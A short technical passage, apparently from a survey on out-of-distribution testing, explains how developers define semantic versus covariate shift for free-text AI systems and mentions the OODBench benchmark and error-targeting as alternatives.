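A system that answers in free text has no fixed label set, so developers have to define semantic shift before they can test for it. For example, a company could list the kinds of request its customer service assistant should handle. A request outside the list would be semantic shift, and a request of a listed kind in unusual wording would be covariate shift. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, avoids the problem by testing common categories under covariate shift.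 Targeting errors also avoids the problem, provided people can agree on which answers are wrong.
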